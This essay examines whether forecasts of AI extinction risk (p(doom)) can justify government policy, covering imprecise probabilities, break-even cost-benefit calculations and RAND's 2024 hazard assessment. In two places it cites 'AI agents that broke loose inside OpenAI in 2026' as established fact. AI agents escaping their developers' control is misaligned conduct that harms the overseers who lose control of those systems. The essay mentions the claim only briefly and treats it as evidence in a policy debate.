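In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to academics making them or companies using them for their own decisions. Someone who quotes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, because anyone can ignore them. But people can't ignore laws, so a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public, and for that it needs an explanation from the forecaster. They think a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

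When an AI model is released openly, anyone can download and modify it. Restricting such releases would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from them. If they asked for the reason, a government could show them the median answer to a survey about extinction risk, but not a frequency or a tested theory that supports that answer.

Stating an estimate as a number can make it seem better supported than it is. Shendruk complains that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific and so lends authority to "an otherwise wild claim". Narayanan and Kapoor add that policymakers turn the numbers back into vague impressions. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call an estimate optimistic only if it were about a thousand times lower.

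This argument is strong against a government that cites only a number, but weaker against one that also cites the reasons behind it, such as the AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026, because citizens can examine those reasons. Reasonable people will still disagree about what to conclude from them. But governments also make decisions about wars and interest rates based on disputed judgements, so legitimacy can't require everyone to agree.

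### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and deliberately leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. They argue that the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions, because those people rely on high estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor would want the same scrutiny applied to low estimates if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

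That is a fair rule for debating a particular restriction, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to argue for their claim in a later essay. It needs an argument because it compares two probabilities of the kind they reject.

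The burden of proof also varies by industry. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it, while a software company generally doesn't. Whether to treat AI companies more like drug companies or software companies is a political choice. An AI disaster could kill people who never used the technology or agreed to its development, so a government that leaves companies alone is also imposing a risk on people without proof that the risk is small.

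### What numbers make possible

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied directly to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, using words such as "negligible" or "very unlikely". Readers interpret these words very differently, so it is hard to hold anyone to them. She asks Narayanan and Kapoor how much restrictions would raise the risk, and what range of estimates their preferred policies would suit.

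Numbers also let people see opinions change. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

That question took about eleven weeks to resolve. For p(doom), Hickman suggests watching who is consistently wrong about AI in the short run. This would identify people who keep misjudging the pace of progress, but in the 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about long-range risk.

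One of Hickman's examples shows another advantage of numbers, though not the one she intended. She imagines two people who put the risk from AI at 1 in a million and 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, they would move to 1 in 1,000 and 10.2%. The less worried person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But a 1% chance of ending up at 1 in 1,000 already amounts to

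0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

which is ten times the risk that this person started with. Anyone who starts at 1 in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance can't rise above 1 in 10,000 when it happens. Had the person said "very unlikely" and then "a bit less unlikely", nobody could have found the mistake.

### Ranges and sets of probabilities

A forecaster can be explicit without being precise. *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that experts should tell decision-makers candidly what they do and don't know. Too much confidence misleads people, but an expert who is too hesitant may lose the argument to someone who overstates the case.

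The simplest remedy is to report a range, but a range can represent several things. It can represent disagreement within a group, as when the middle half of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. It can also represent one person's uncertainty between several values, which they can weight and average into a single number.

Imprecise probability is for people who think the evidence doesn't support any particular weights. They represent their belief as a set of probabilities, for example every value from 0.1% to 10%, and apply Bayes' theorem to each when new evidence arrives. An action is clearly right if it is best for every probability in the set. If it is best for only some of them, the set doesn't determine whether to take it.

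The ends of the range need reasons too. If someone tries to avoid all judgement by starting with every value from 0% to 100%, the range will still run from 0% to 100% after any amount of ordinary evidence, because Bayes' theorem never moves a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

The main philosophical objection comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, who argues that a perfectly rational person always has exact probabilities. He imagines someone offered two bets, one straight after the other. In a version with small stakes, bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. With a single probability p for the claim, the expected values are

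bet A: 15 − 25p

bet B: 25p − 10

Bet A is worth taking when p is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%, so anyone with an exact probability will want at least one. But suppose a person's set of probabilities runs from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A then ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. The person may refuse each bet in turn, and so miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. They could adopt a rule of accepting B after refusing A, but Elga sees no reason why refusing A should change the value of B.

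In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. A government can also reduce the problem by considering its choices together. If one programme is beneficial when AI is dangerous and another when it is safe, the government should check whether the pair is worth having before rejecting each for lack of evidence.

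### Confidence as a separate report

A forecaster can also give a single probability and separately state their confidence in its basis. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, divide this confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate is likely to change with further study.

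In classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence behind a probability doesn't directly affect the decision. A 5% risk calculated from records and a 5% risk based on a hunch give the same expected loss. Friedman and Zeckhauser say that reliability still matters ethically, because many people think a government should not cause harm without concrete evidence. For example, a jury is supposed to acquit a defendant if the only evidence is hearsay, even if the defendant is probably guilty.

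They give an example from 2007, when US intelligence analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme. They could not find the other facilities such a programme would need, so the head of the CIA, Michael Hayden, reported the conclusion with low confidence. President Bush had a policy of striking first only against imminent threats, and decided not to attack.

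In 2011, one CIA official put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, and another put it at 60%. President Obama ordered a raid anyway. His advisers had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left if they waited. Bush, by contrast, lost little by waiting, because the Syrian reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether professionals use these distinctions. They gave 223 students at the US National War College, most of them military officers, three invented decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. The descriptions varied the probability of facts that success depended on (for example, a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were there) and each part of the confidence in that probability. The probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of new information all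 affected support for acting, while the effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed statistical significance. The prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether the students wanted to wait.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that AI forecasts do badly on the reliability of evidence and the range of opinion. They don't discuss the remaining part of it, which may support the opposite conclusion. In the 2023 study, even a top question would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. If the estimates are unlikely to improve much in the next few years, waiting for a better number is a poor reason to delay a decision.

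### The break-even probability

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, notes that cost-benefit analysis works well when analysts can quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. When they can't, leaving out a possible catastrophe can seriously distort the result, because that amounts to giving the catastrophe a probability of zero. Analysts can instead calculate how high the probability would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost.

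Suppose a precaution costs C and cuts the risk by a fraction r, and the disaster would cause a loss L. If the disaster has probability p, the expected benefit is p × r × L. This equals the cost when

p = C / (r × L)

There are about 8.2 billion people. If we value each life at $1 million and ignore everything else, the loss from extinction, L, is $8.2 quadrillion. A precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth and costs $100 billion then breaks even at a probability of extinction of about 0.012%. One that cuts the risk by the same fraction but costs $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's annual output, breaks even at about 1.2%.

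| Estimate | Probability | Expected benefit | Worth $100 billion? | Worth $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | $160 million | no | no |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.12% | $1 trillion | yes | no |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $3.1 trillion | yes | no |
| AI experts, 2022 | 3% | $25 trillion | yes | yes |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 20% | $160 trillion | yes | yes |

(The table treats every estimate as a probability that everyone dies, although some of them include outcomes that people would survive.)

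Most published estimates are high enough to justify the $100 billion precaution. The sceptics and the concerned group could both support it without settling their argument. They would have to settle it before agreeing on the $10 trillion precaution, because the 1.2% risk needed to justify it falls between their estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but checking whether the estimates are high enough to justify a policy also allows some that would waste money if the risk were zero.

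Estimates of the fraction r are no better grounded than estimates of p. If the precaution cuts the risk by only 1%, the thresholds rise to 0.12% and 12%. If it cuts the risk by 0.1%, spending $10 trillion would not be worthwhile even if extinction were certain. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI increases the risk, r is negative for that policy, and the policy is not justified at any value of p. Their disagreement with people who want restrictions is therefore partly about r, and a better estimate of p would not resolve it.

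The two quantities may also be related. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, the risk is 20% and research can cut it by 1%, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points. If it is easy, the risk is 0.2% and research can cut it by half, a reduction of 0.1 points. The average reduction is therefore 0.15 points. Multiplying the average risk (10.1%) by the average cut (25.5%) instead gives 2.6 points, which makes the research look 17 times as valuable as it is.

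The size of L raises a different problem, because some people include all the future lives that extinction would prevent. With 10 million billion future people valued at $1 million each, the $100 billion precaution breaks even at a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. At such low probabilities, almost any disaster someone can imagine justifies the expense. The precaution itself might cause extinction, and that possibility would justify spending just as much to guard against it.

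The cost C should include any benefits of AI that a precaution delays or prevents. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, model a planner who weighs much faster economic growth against the risk that AI takes over and humans go extinct. They conclude that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety. If the risk can't be eliminated, they find that the planner may prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at every kind of economically valuable work.

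Their result depends on assuming that extra wealth eventually stops making people much better off. As an illustration, let the value of life today be 1, and suppose no amount of wealth could raise it above 1.25. A gamble between such wealth and extinction is then worth taking only if

(1 − p) × 1.25 > 1

or if p is below 20%. If there is no such ceiling, enough wealth can justify almost any risk short of certain extinction. Two people with the same p(doom) could therefore disagree about whether to build the technology because they disagree about what wealth is worth.

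### How RAND compared the hazards

The US government faced the problem of comparing AI with better-understood dangers after Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risks. RAND prepared one covering six hazards. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, put them in a single table, but without giving each a probability. (Anu Narayanan of RAND is not the Arvind Narayanan who wrote the essay with Kapoor.)

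| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | once in about 10 million years | geological record and astronomical observations |
| Nuclear war | estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80% | direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable |
| AI catastrophe | "deeply uncertain", and dependent on human decisions | little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

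Willis and colleagues explain that the evidence for many of the probabilities is too sparse, and that structured surveys of experts would probably not help with a risk as new as AI. They mention surveys in which the typical answer for an AI catastrophe was 2% to 5%, but treat these answers as information about what researchers think. They add that comparing such different hazards mainly by probability would hide more than it revealed.

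Willis and colleagues asked the same questions about every hazard: how it would cause harm, what the consequences would be, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. The answers show which parts of a causal chain researchers understand and where someone could intervene. For asteroids, the possible actions include detection, deflection and evacuation. For AI, they include testing systems, monitoring them after release and keeping the ability to modify or withdraw them. Willis and colleagues left out plans for recovering from an AI catastrophe because they thought one could happen in too many undefined ways.

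They also plotted the hazards on a chart by quality of evidence and geographical extent of damage. Small asteroids are in the corner for well-understood, regional dangers, for which governments can use ordinary emergency planning. AI that escapes human control is in the opposite corner, for poorly understood, global dangers. For these, they recommend research and a mixture of measures, including some that would help in many kinds of disaster, such as making governments and societies more resilient.

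The most useful warning from Willis and colleagues is that low confidence does not mean low probability. Readers can easily mistake a missing estimate for AI for an estimate of zero, especially beside a precise figure for asteroids. The authors come close to encouraging this mistake when they write that there is no compelling evidence that a highly capable AI could escape human control within 30 years. They wrote this before the OpenAI agents broke loose, and a lack of evidence that something could happen is weak reassurance when few people have been able to test it.

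Their approach helps a government choose what to do about each hazard, but it helps less with dividing a budget among hazards. Officials who divide the budget will still compare the probabilities, if only in their heads. A break-even calculation would at least show them what they are assuming.

### Scenarios instead of numbers

In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to begin serious conversations about AI. He observes that people make predictions for many reasons besides improving a decision, including small talk, attention and reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that came true.

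Harford mainly argues that even with an accurate number, people may not know what to prepare for. He retells a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenarios, in which planners at a large maker of mainframe computers carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. They had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it, and much of the demand went to laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks they should have thrown away their graphs and hired a science-fiction writer.

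The same can happen with p(doom). If a 5% risk comes entirely from terrorists using AI to design a virus, a government needs stockpiles of protective equipment and controls on laboratories. If it comes entirely from AI systems escaping control, the government needs better oversight of training and a way to shut down data centres. A government that knows only the 5% figure can't choose between these precautions, but detailed scenarios would at least show it what each one is meant to stop.

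Scenarios don't show how much to spend, though. Even if the mainframe company had foreseen the laptop, it would have needed a forecast of demand to decide how many to build.
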